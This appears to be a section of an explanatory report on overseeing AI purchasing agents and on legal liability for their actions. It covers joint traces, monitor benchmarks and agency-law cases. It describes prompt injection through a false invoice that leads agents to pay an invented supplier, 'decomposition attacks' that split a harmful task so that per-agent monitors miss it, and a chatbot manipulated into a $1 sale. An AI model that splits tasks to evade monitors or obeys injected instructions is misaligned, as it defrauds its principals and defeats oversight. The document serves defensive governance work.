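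Enforcing a limit also requires checking the details of each authorisation. TrustBound takes the price from the signed checkout and rejects a $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim that the price is $1. Otherwise, an agent could spend $200 while using only $1 of its budget.

*ActWithin* (2026) shows why a company may want to limit how many planned payments an agent can replace with approved alternatives, as well as the amount involved. A cap on the amount must be high enough for the largest legitimate replacement, so it also allows several smaller, mistaken ones. In one example, such a cap allows three mistaken replacements worth 12 units in total. Limiting the agent to one replacement reduces the total to 4 units.

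Signed records also make disputes easier to settle, but they reduce privacy somewhat. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, recommends that every company involved in a task record the same reference number, which would give these records the shared identifier they usually lack. But companies could use the number to link a buyer's purchases, so Luitel suggests making it short-lived and showing it only to those involved in the task.

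The purchasing company could reasonably combine these approaches. It could give each provider a small share so that routine orders don't have to wait, and keep the rest in a central account for large payments such as the chairs. Zhu and Wang suggest basing the shares on expected demand. The company still couldn't spend more than $10,000, as long as it subtracted each share from the central account before handing it out.

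## Monitoring across agents and systems

A spending limit can cap the purchasing agent's total spending, but it won't stop a single $6,000 payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. To catch that payment, an overseer has to connect the payments system's log with the document drive's log, which shows that an agent created the supplier.

A trace is the ordered record of what one agent instance received, decided and did. If the company merges the traces of several instances with the logs of the services they use, it gets a joint trace. A monitor, which might be a set of rules, an AI model or a person, can then check the joint trace for harmful sequences.

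### Turning separate logs into one record

Suppose one instance of the agent reads a false invoice on Monday and adds the supplier to the company's records. On Thursday, another instance pays the supplier. The relevant part of the joint trace might look like this:

| Time | Whose log | Entry | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | Mail service | Instance 12 opened an invoice from outside the company | T-104 |
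| Mon 9:02 | Document drive | Instance 12 added a supplier with account 5520-4417 | T-104 |
| Thu 14:10 | Instance 31 | Received a request to pay outstanding invoices | T-367 |
| Thu 14:12 | Payments system | Instance 31 paid $6,000 to account 5520-4417 | T-367 |

The company can use the task reference to find every entry about one job, as long as each service records it. The reference links the invoice to the new supplier record, but it doesn't link Monday's entries to Thursday's, because adding the supplier and paying it were separate tasks. The account number links the two days because it appears in both logs. Software can search for repeated values like this if both services record the full number in a comparable format. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records in much the same way after the July attack.

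The order of the entries also has to be right. If an agent creates a supplier record and pays the supplier 30 seconds later, but the payments system's clock is a minute slow, the joint trace will show the payment first. The company can set all its clocks from one trusted source. It can also have each entry refer to the one that prompted it, so that the order doesn't depend on clocks alone.

An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong, so the joint trace should include logs from the services that received its requests. Investigators can check messages between agents in a similar way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a joint trace in which each message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. If the two copies differ, or one is missing, an investigator knows something went wrong.

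The company also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. A common method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text and that changes if the text does. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Editing Monday's entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company can detect the edit if it regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place that neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change. This makes the log tamper-evident, but an entry could still have been false when a service wrote it, and actions that no service logged will be missing.

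Connected logs aren't necessarily useful. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in an August 2026 guide that a log may be useless in a real incident if it arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. Central storage can make this worse if it strips out context or delays the data. A company might therefore keep the full originals with each service and copy only the fields it needs for matching.

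### A harmful task that no single trace reveals

Pramod and colleagues' October 2026 paper contains a general argument for monitoring agents jointly. It concerns what they call a decomposition attack, in which someone divides a harmful task into requests that look innocent:

1. The parts achieve the harmful goal together, but none achieves it alone.
2. A coordinating agent gives each part to a different sub-agent.
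3. Each sub-agent's trace therefore contains only one harmless part.
4. A monitor that reads each of these traces separately never has enough information to identify the goal, however capable it is.
5. A monitor that reads the traces together does.

A dishonest employee could have one sub-agent add a supplier, another file an invoice from that supplier and a third pay the invoice, and each sub-agent's trace would show a routine job.

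The conclusion follows from the definition, since a task counts only if no single trace reveals it. It is uncertain how often real tasks divide this way. Pramod and colleagues make the argument in an appendix and say their results don't depend on it. They didn't test monitors on tasks divided among several agents.

The experiments used about 6,200 conversations, each between a user, one agent and its tools. An AI model wrote nearly all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, starting from tasks in earlier tests. The researchers then compared 17 monitor configurations. The comparison most relevant to the argument is between a monitor that reads only the agent's current message and one that reads the whole conversation so far.

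A monitor's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. On divided tasks, the single-message monitor scored 0.90 and the whole-conversation monitor 0.96. With false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations, the single-message monitor caught 78% of the harmful ones and the whole-conversation monitor caught 96%.

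The wider view helped, but the monitor with the narrow view could still detect some problems. Real requests often contain clues, and the model that wrote the conversations sometimes acted on the overall goal early, which may have added more clues. Sub-agents that know only their own part of the job might reveal less. These results support giving a monitor more context, but we can't use them to estimate how much a joint trace would improve detection across agents.

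A company may be able to catch a divided task without merging every trace. Pramod and colleagues point out that the coordinating agent's trace contains all the parts, because that agent sent them out. That trace is therefore the natural one to check. But if a fraudster sends the parts directly to separate agents, no agent's trace contains them all. If some of the agents belong to other companies, the monitor can see only the messages that pass between the companies.

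### More context is not always better

A monitor's instructions can matter more than how much it reads. In the same experiments, some conversations contained a prompt injection in a tool's output instead of a divided task. A monitor that read everything and was told to judge the intent of the tasks scored 0.52, barely better than chance. When told to judge the agent's latest action, with the same context, it scored 0.985.

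The timing of an alert also matters. In one 72-message conversation, a user gets an agent to steal employees' passwords. The agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the theft at message 68. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alert came between these two stages. On divided tasks, the best monitor did so in 50% of cases and the whole-conversation monitor that judged intent in 17%.

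Most of the mistimed alerts came early, often during preparatory steps. Only one of 21 early alerts the researchers sampled followed a conversation with nothing harmful in it, which makes the mistiming less serious. Still, a monitor that stops work at the first odd request will stop many legitimate jobs.

The amount a monitor has to read is another limit. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages to follow a 72-message conversation, and would read 26,280 to follow ten such traces separately. If the company merged the ten into one trace of 720 messages, the monitor would read 259,560, about ten times as many. The company could check less often, or have the monitor keep a short summary of what matters. Both systems below keep a compact record instead of rereading the whole history.

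### Following a phone number from contacts to mail

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint that every agent's actions pass through before they take effect. It converts clicks, API calls and tool requests into records with the same fields, including session, agent, action type, target, content and time. One set of rules can then cover agents built with different software.

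In one of their examples, data moves from a contacts list to a calendar and then into an email. With two agents, it might work like this:

1. A scheduling agent looks up a colleague's phone number. The software that performs the lookup passes the result to the checkpoint, which records the number, its source and the fact that it is sensitive.
2. The agent writes the number in a calendar note. The checkpoint recognises it, but suppose company policy allows this.
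3. A second agent, which has read only the calendar, tries to email the note to someone outside the company.
4. The checkpoint finds the number in the email, matches it to the contacts list and blocks the email under a rule against sending contact details outside.

The second agent may not know where the number came from. The checkpoint relies on its own observations rather than the agent's account, because an agent could be mistaken about a value's origin or invent it.

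Simple rules and value matching come first because they are fast, taking under half a millisecond in at least 99% of cases. If they don't settle the matter, language models assess what the action means. Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 300 controlled cases | 95.4% | 7.8% |
| 200 further cases covering more kinds of threat | 96.1% | 6.4% |
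| 1,220 cases from the AgentDojo test | 96.6% | 2.0% |
| 98 runs on an emulated Android phone | 82.5% | 3.5% |

A rival system given the same session history got 279 of the 300 cases right, compared with 282 for OpenAgentFlow, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the history itself. But the monitor must be able to use that history. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, blocked 78% of unsafe actions originally but only 53% when given more context.

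OpenAgentFlow's rules couldn't settle 41% of the actions in the AgentDojo cases, so it sent those to a language model for a final decision. When the same model judged all 1,220 actions instead, it blocked 11.4% of the safe ones. The reported rates imply that it caught seven more unsafe actions than OpenAgentFlow but wrongly blocked about 99 safe ones, compared with 17 for OpenAgentFlow.

These tests are weaker evidence for monitoring across agents, because the part that followed data across agents and services covered only three chains with 14 stages in total. OpenAgentFlow blocked the unsafe reuse and allowed the safe chain, which shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably. It also missed some disguised sensitive values and flagged some harmless numbers as sensitive. It can't detect actions that bypass the checkpoint.

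Its memory covers only one session, so it might not connect a supplier added on Monday to a payment made on Thursday. To connect them, the company needs a record that lasts beyond one session and covers all its agents.

### Rules about whole sequences

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes writing rules about an agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. For example, a company might allow an agent to read confidential data and to send email, but forbid it to email an outsider after reading that data. Ordinary access control can't express this rule because it checks the proposed action without the steps that led to it.

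A rule in this framework can use the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed action, and a shared state that records relevant facts about all the company's agents. In the paper's example, a bank separates its advisers from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they break the bank's rule against mixing the two sides' information. To enforce the rule, the bank has to record which side's data each agent has accessed.

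The purchasing company could add supplier records to its shared state in the same way. A rule could then block any payment to a supplier that an agent added, unless an employee has confirmed the supplier. When instance 31 tries to pay on Thursday, the software finds in the shared state that an agent added the supplier on Monday, and blocks the payment. It doesn't have to determine whether the invoice is false or whether the two instances were part of one plan.

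The software keeps only the facts that its rules need, such as the most sensitive data an agent has read, so it doesn't have to reread the full path. Each rule must give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can rerun a decision and confirm the result.

Most rules simply return 0 if the action is allowed or 1 if it isn't. Others return an estimated probability that the action would break the rule. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores with this formula, where *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the scores from *n* rules:

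*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

Here *v* is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If any rule returns 1, *v* is 1. If three rules each return 0.1:

*v* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271

This calculation assumes that the three violations are independent, meaning that breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking the others. The true probability would be 0.1 if the three rules were always broken together and 0.3 if no two ever were. Rules about the same email, such as one on sensitive data and one on outside recipients, are likely to be broken together, so 0.271 is probably too high for them.

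This could cause trouble as a company adds rules. If ten rules each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, which might block the action even though no single rule would. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend first running new rules without enforcing them, to see what they would block.

The scores are also rough. Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's authors work, has built a version of the system. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violations, so a result of 0.271 from these scores doesn't mean a 27.1% chance of a violation. The paper reports no experiments, so its value lies mainly in the yes-or-no rules, which don't depend on accurate probabilities.

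### Blocking an action or raising an alarm afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it happens and block it, or read the logs afterwards and alert someone. Only blocking prevents harm that the company can't undo. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the median gap between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completed harm was ten messages for divided tasks and two for prompt injections. An alert that arrives three messages after the commitment will usually be too late to stop an injection, even before adding the time a person needs to respond.

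A monitor that blocks payments will also stop some legitimate ones, which someone then has to review. If the purchasing company makes 400 payments a day and the monitor wrongly stops 2% of them, that means eight reviews a day, or about 31 at the 7.8% rate from OpenAgentFlow's controlled cases.

The company must also decide whether all its agents stop or continue unsupervised if the monitor fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that stopping is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the company to guarantee control. This default makes the whole company dependent on the monitor.

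Alerts sent after an agent acts can draw on more evidence, including logs that arrive hours later. They may also be the only option when a vendor runs the agent and gives the company logs but no way to intervene. Even a blocking system can miss a violation when many agents act at once, if its shared state is out of date. In Kyvvu's version, updates to that state can be slightly delayed.

The purchasing company would probably use both blocks and alerts. It could block payments to unconfirmed suppliers, since the rule is simple and the loss may be permanent. An alert might be enough for unusual patterns of reading or ordering, where a monitor is more often wrong and the company can still cancel.

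### What three US agencies recommend

The advice that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test agents, consists of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents break out of their limits. Its title refers to "super intelligence", which is now the US government's official term for AI, as ExecutiveGov explains. According to the National Law Review, the recommendations on monitoring and logs include:

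- defining each agent's intended boundaries and scope of action
- monitoring the agent's reasoning and outputs, as well as the software, machine and network around it
- keeping agents away from the monitors and logs
- placing "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits
- attacking the monitors to test them, and assuming that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it
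- keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it recorded
- preserving actions that a control rejected, as well as those that succeeded

Rejected actions are easy to overlook. If a payments system rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth, a log of completed payments shows only one ordinary payment.

The agencies also recommend checking whether similar agents were involved in an incident, which is much easier with records that cover all of them. Before restarting the agents, an organisation should confirm that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

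A TechRadar article by a writer with a commercial interest objects that the agencies leave identity records off the list of things to monitor. The objection has some merit. In the invented-supplier case, the supplier portal, the drive and the payments system are outside the machine the agent runs on, so records of which credential reached each service would help connect the steps. The agencies do address identity elsewhere. They recommend revoking any credentials that an agent accessed, and ExecutiveGov notes that their document refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The gap is therefore narrower than the article implies, but it remains because protecting a token isn't the same as monitoring its use.

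Identity records wouldn't be enough on their own either. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants found that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents.

The practices also define a control incident as one in which nobody instructed the agent, and they count a prompt injection as an instruction. The definition would therefore exclude a false invoice that tricks the purchasing agent, although most of the recommended monitoring would still help. Companies that only deploy agents have some separate advice. For example, the US and four allied governments issued guidance in spring 2026 that calls for rigorous monitoring and explicit accountability, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic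 AI System Security*.

NIST plans to study how to trace the behaviour of AI systems and may update its general guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The dangers of one view of everything

A joint trace good enough to catch fraud can also reveal a lot about people. The purchasing agent's records include employees' emails, suppliers' prices and the reasons for each decision. If employees do much of their work through agents, a manager with the joint trace could follow their working day almost minute by minute. Kaptein and colleagues note that an audit trail contains the sensitive data it is supposed to protect. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

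Monitoring all agents from one place also concentrates power. Whoever writes the monitor's rules can stop any agent in the company, and whoever controls the logs can decide which misconduct others find out about. An attacker who takes over the system could approve forbidden actions and hide the evidence. If one platform held the combined agent traces of many companies, its operator could learn what competing companies pay and whom they buy from.

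Three remedies can reduce these risks, but each also makes the joint trace less useful.

The short-lived reference numbers that Luitel suggested for payments would also make it harder for outsiders to link an agent's tasks. However, catching the invented supplier required linking two tasks. The company could keep a private list of which references belong together, but whoever holds that list would be able to link all of the agent's tasks.

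Selective disclosure lets a service reveal only the facts that an overseer needs. For example, two companies could check whether the same bank account appears in both their logs by comparing fingerprints of the account numbers. They would need to compute the fingerprints with a shared secret key, because otherwise anyone could try every possible account number until one matched. The method finds only exact matches, so an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted would still need to read the records.

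**Limited retention.** A company can delete detailed records sooner than basic ones. Kaptein and colleagues suggest always keeping basic facts about each decision, but storing the content of each step under stricter controls and opening it only to investigate an incident. Even basic facts can be revealing, though, and investigators may need the content months later. Help Net Security reports that the baseline for US federal agencies is six months for logs staff can search immediately and a year for logs they can retrieve. Six months would have comfortably covered OpenAI's delay in notifying the Australian government.

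Keeping every log can be impractical. A 2021 US directive required agencies to retain far more logs after several lacked the records to investigate major attacks. The White House budget office replaced it in May 2026 after finding that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor affordable for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026). The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the need for evidence with their privacy duties before an incident, because it is harder to do during one.

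How much of the agents' activity a company needs to see depends on the purpose. To investigate a payment after it is made, the company can leave each log where it is and combine the relevant entries once someone has a good reason. To block a payment beforehand, it needs a shared record that is continuously updated, but that record can be quite small. For example, the company can enforce a rule against paying unconfirmed suppliers without seeing anyone's email, using a list of the suppliers that agents have added and whether an employee has confirmed each one.

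## Who is bound and who answers

A company may have to keep promises its AI agents made, even if monitoring may show that they promised too much. Whether it must depends on contract law and on agency law, which covers when one person's actions bind another. If the company loses money, the person who has to explain what happened need not be the person who has to pay.

### Four separate questions

An investigator could ask four questions about the $6,000 payment in the invented-supplier fraud.

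| Question | Answer for the invented supplier | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which process acted? | Instance 12 added the supplier and instance 31 paid it | Logs that identify each instance |
| Under whose authority? | The IT manager gave access to the supplier records, and the finance manager supplied the payments key | A record of each grant |
| Who must explain it? | Nobody, unless the company has given someone the job | A rule or contract that names a person |
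| Who bears the loss? | The company, unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, an insurer or a vendor | Contracts and the general law |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Someone with a good log might identify instance 31 in seconds, but software can't repay $6,000. The finance manager authorised the agent to pay invoices but may know less about this payment than the engineer who configured it. The company could also lose the money even if none of its employees did anything wrong.

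An outsider, such as a supplier, who can show that an electronic order came from a company often doesn't have to work out which copy of the company's AI agent sent it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, attributes an order to a company if it was the company's act, and the official comments treat the acts of the company's software as its own.

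### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law doesn't quite fit software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software isn't a legal person and can't consent. Lawyers often apply the rules by analogy anyway, and McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) calls agency law an intuitive fit for deciding whether a company should be held responsible for its chatbot.

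There are two main ways an agent can bind its principal. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives the definitions from an influential summary of American law:

- An agent has **actual authority** if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action.
- An agent has **apparent authority** if someone else reasonably believes that it has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated or did.

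Actual authority is harder to apply to AI than apparent authority, which depends on what the customer or supplier believes. Actual authority depends on what the agent believes, and it is unclear whether an AI agent believes anything. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a university law journal, avoids this problem by treating a chatbot's actual authority as the protocols and scripts that the business gave it.

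Suppose the head of procurement instructs the purchasing agent never to spend more than $20,000 on one order, and it orders $30,000 of desks. The agent has no actual authority to place that order. But the supplier knows only that the company opened an account for the agent and paid for several earlier orders of about that size. The supplier could reasonably believe that this order was authorised too, so the order may bind the company despite the private instruction.

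An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, specifies that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. If the purchasing agent emails a landlord who has never dealt with the company and offers to sign a five-year lease, the landlord needs some evidence from the company itself that the agent has authority to sign.

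The other party's belief also has to be reasonable. McDermott discusses a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevy Tahoe for $1 after a customer manipulated it with carefully written prompts. Nobody could reasonably have thought that the dealership sold cars this way. McDermott thinks the chatbot might have formed a valid contract if the customer had offered the full sticker price.

### The US rule on electronic agents

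Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract can bind a company even if no employee ever read it. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form one with a person. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

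Its drafters had simpler software in mind, such as an online bookshop or a carmaker's system for reordering parts. They treated such programs as tools and held that the necessary intention came from a person's decision to program and use them. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if that happened.

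Section 14 provides only that a contract "may" be formed, so a court still has to apply the ordinary rules on offer, acceptance and mistake. The Act covers only parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from how they behaved.

The Act protects individuals who make mistakes more than it protects companies whose agents make them. A carpenter who types a price of $60 instead of $600 when dealing with the purchasing agent may be able to escape the deal if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The carpenter must also notify the company promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. If the agent makes the mistake, the company can't use this rule and has to rely on any checking procedure the parties agreed to or on the general law of mistake.

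Rules may differ in other countries. In the UK, the law firm Cripps (2026) points out that a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller brings them sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract is made. An AI agent may accept terms without showing them to anyone, so it is less clear whether those terms bind the consumer using it.

### Ten promises and one limit

Suppose the company has set aside $100,000 for furniture. On the same morning, ten instances of its purchasing agent each accept a $20,000 offer from a different supplier, for a total of $200,000.

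Nobody authorised that total, but all ten contracts may bind the company if $20,000 is a normal order for this buyer. Each supplier's claim depends on its own order and on what the company led that supplier to believe, and no supplier can see the other nine orders.

The agent's actual authority may have run out after the fifth order, but the company's private budget doesn't change what the other suppliers reasonably believed. The company would have a better argument that it isn't bound if all ten orders had gone to one supplier, which might have noticed that an office of forty people was buying four hundred desks.

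An internal limit is therefore much more useful against suppliers who know about it. Telling them that the agents may spend $100,000 a month would do little, because no supplier could find out how much was left. The company could instead notify every supplier that an order is valid only with a confirmation number, which the shared ledger issues once it has reserved the money. A supplier that delivered without a number would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the order was authorised. The ledger's limit would then also help limit which orders legally bind the company, provided suppliers receive the notice before they accept orders.

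### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the same site that said the reduction wasn't available after travel.

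Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also said customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

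Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that it was careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, and that this caused a loss. Rivers didn't decide whether the chatbot could make a contract for Air Canada. The case is therefore good support for holding a company responsible for misleading information, but only indirect support for holding it to an agent's promises.

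Missing evidence also hurt Air Canada's defence. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that argument. It gave no evidence of the reduced fare either, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 for each flight. A company that can't produce its agents' records could lose in the same way.

This was a small claim, decided on documents without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer who thinks the judgment affects only its own case. According to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), the judgment doesn't bind courts in England and Wales, though it probably reflects how they would approach a similar dispute.

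Some commentary draws broader conclusions from *Moffatt*. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model says, but it cites no other ruling. Its other main example never led to a judgment. In April 2025, a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and a co-founder publicly disowned the rule.

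### Rulings in Munich and Hangzhou

Two rulings from 2026 point in different directions. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that on 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

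In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a user named Liang asked about a university and the chatbot gave the wrong location for its main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court, where Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

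The court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity to express an intention. Sixth Tone reports that the court also found the developer had never authorised the system to express intentions on the company's behalf. It found the developer not at fault, since it had warned users about possible errors. The law firm Gowling WLG notes the judgment is final and reads it as meaning AI can't act as an agent or representative.

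That reading doesn't necessarily free the purchasing company from its agents' orders, because the facts are very different. Liang's chatbot answered general questions and nobody had set it up to offer compensation, whereas the purchasing company gave its agent an account specifically to place orders. A court that refused to call the software an agent could still treat each order as the company's own act, carried out with a tool. The Munich ruling doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerned false statements about other people, not promises.

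England has no leading case, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm from AI. As Freshfields explains, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so people or organisations must bear responsibility. It concludes that existing law is largely adequate, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, and it covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

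A company that successfully argues its agent lacked authority may still have a legal obligation. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other ways obligations can arise, including misrepresentation and statutory duties to handle disputes or correct errors. An agent can create some of these obligations without promising anything. If a supplier emails a formal complaint to the purchasing mailbox and the agent files it as routine correspondence, the company could miss a legal deadline that no employee knew about.

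### The problem of many hands

These rulings determine which organisation pays, but not which person deserves blame. Two well-known arguments suggest that nobody may deserve it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Applied to the invented supplier, the argument goes like this:

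1. People are to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it and knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to.
2. Each manager granted one permission, which couldn't have caused the loss by itself.
3. None of them knew about the other permissions, and none could reasonably have been expected to.
4. Therefore no manager is to blame for the loss, even though their decisions together made it possible.

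Thompson thought we should still blame individuals, judging each person by their own contribution and accepting ignorance as an excuse only when the person couldn't be expected to know better. He rejected both the view that responsibility always belongs to the person at the top and the view that it belongs only to the group.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. The IT manager could have asked which systems rely on the supplier records before letting an agent edit them. Ignorance is a poor excuse if asking would have taken five minutes. It is a better excuse if the company had no list of its agents' permissions and nobody responsible for answering, but then whoever ran the approval process has to explain why. The argument is strongest when a company has made nobody responsible for reviewing agents' permissions as a whole.

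### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a different argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), about machines that learn:

1. People can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it.
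3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So it may do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The problem of many hands arises from dividing decisions among people, so it could occur even with entirely predictable software. The responsibility gap could arise even if one person owned the agent and had granted every permission. The purchasing agent may raise both problems.

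The second premise is only partly true of current agents. Nobody can reliably predict a single action, but operators can test how often an agent makes a given kind of mistake. In the recorded tests that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed, agents that encountered the same malicious instruction usually took the same action. A company that has seen such results can't claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

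The first premise is more doubtful, because a person can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting exactly what will happen. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, the finance manager can know that an agent with a payments key might pay a false invoice without foreseeing which one.

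A defender of Matthias could answer that this makes the manager responsible for a careless grant, not for everything that follows from it. Two managers might be equally careless, but one's agent might lose $6,000 and the other's $6 million. It seems unfair to blame the second manager a thousand times as much. This is a good objection to proportioning blame to the loss, but a much weaker one to making someone explain the loss or pay for it, since neither has to depend on blame. An employer may have to compensate people for an employee's mistake even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

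### Should whoever grants authority answer for its combined use?

One response to both arguments is to hold whoever grants an agent authority responsible for what the agent does with that authority in combination with everything else it holds. That person chose to grant the authority, usually benefits from it, and could have refused until someone explained what else the agent could do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, similarly treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task.

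The rule works well if one party granted all of the agent's access, but it is harder to apply when several parties each granted some. Suppose a shop owner hires a bookkeeping firm, which runs an agent that uses a payments company's tool. A fraudster emails an invoice for $6,000 from an invented supplier, and the agent adds the supplier and pays.

| Party | What it contributed | What it could have known |
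|---|---|---|
| Shop owner (the user) | Access to the mailbox and permission to pay invoices | That strangers can email the shop |
| Bookkeeping firm (the deployer) | An instruction to add any supplier missing from the records | Everything the agent could do |
| Payments company (the tool provider) | A tool that can both add payees and pay them | What its tool could do, but not what the agent would read |

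If any one of them had withheld its part, the agent couldn't have made the payment. Under the rule as stated, all three would therefore answer for the whole loss, including a payments company that has never heard of the shop. That would be too broad, and it could recreate the original problem by leaving each of them waiting for the others to act.

A better version would assign responsibility to whoever combined the permissions and could have found out what they allowed. In this case, that is the bookkeeping firm, which chose the tool, wrote the instruction and had access to the agent's records.

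Who should answer depends on the facts. If the shop owner had connected the payments tool without telling the firm, the owner would have created the combination. If the payments company had added the power to create payees in an update and told nobody, it should answer, because neither of the others could reasonably have known. If both changes had happened in the same week, nobody could have seen the combination. A rule can still settle in advance who bears the loss in that case, but this shouldn't be treated as a finding of fault.

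Longer chains make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain, with every agent acting as an "unthinking router". For irreversible tasks, they call for stricter "liability firebreaks". In the bookkeeping example, a firebreak might require the firm either to accept responsibility for any payment to a new supplier or to stop and ask the shop owner.

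The parties can avoid much of the argument by agreeing beforehand who pays for a loss. But the shop owner may have a contract only with the bookkeeping firm. The law firm Slaughter and May says these issues are harder to resolve without a contract, when the outcome often depends on negligence. The owner would then have to show that the payments company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss.

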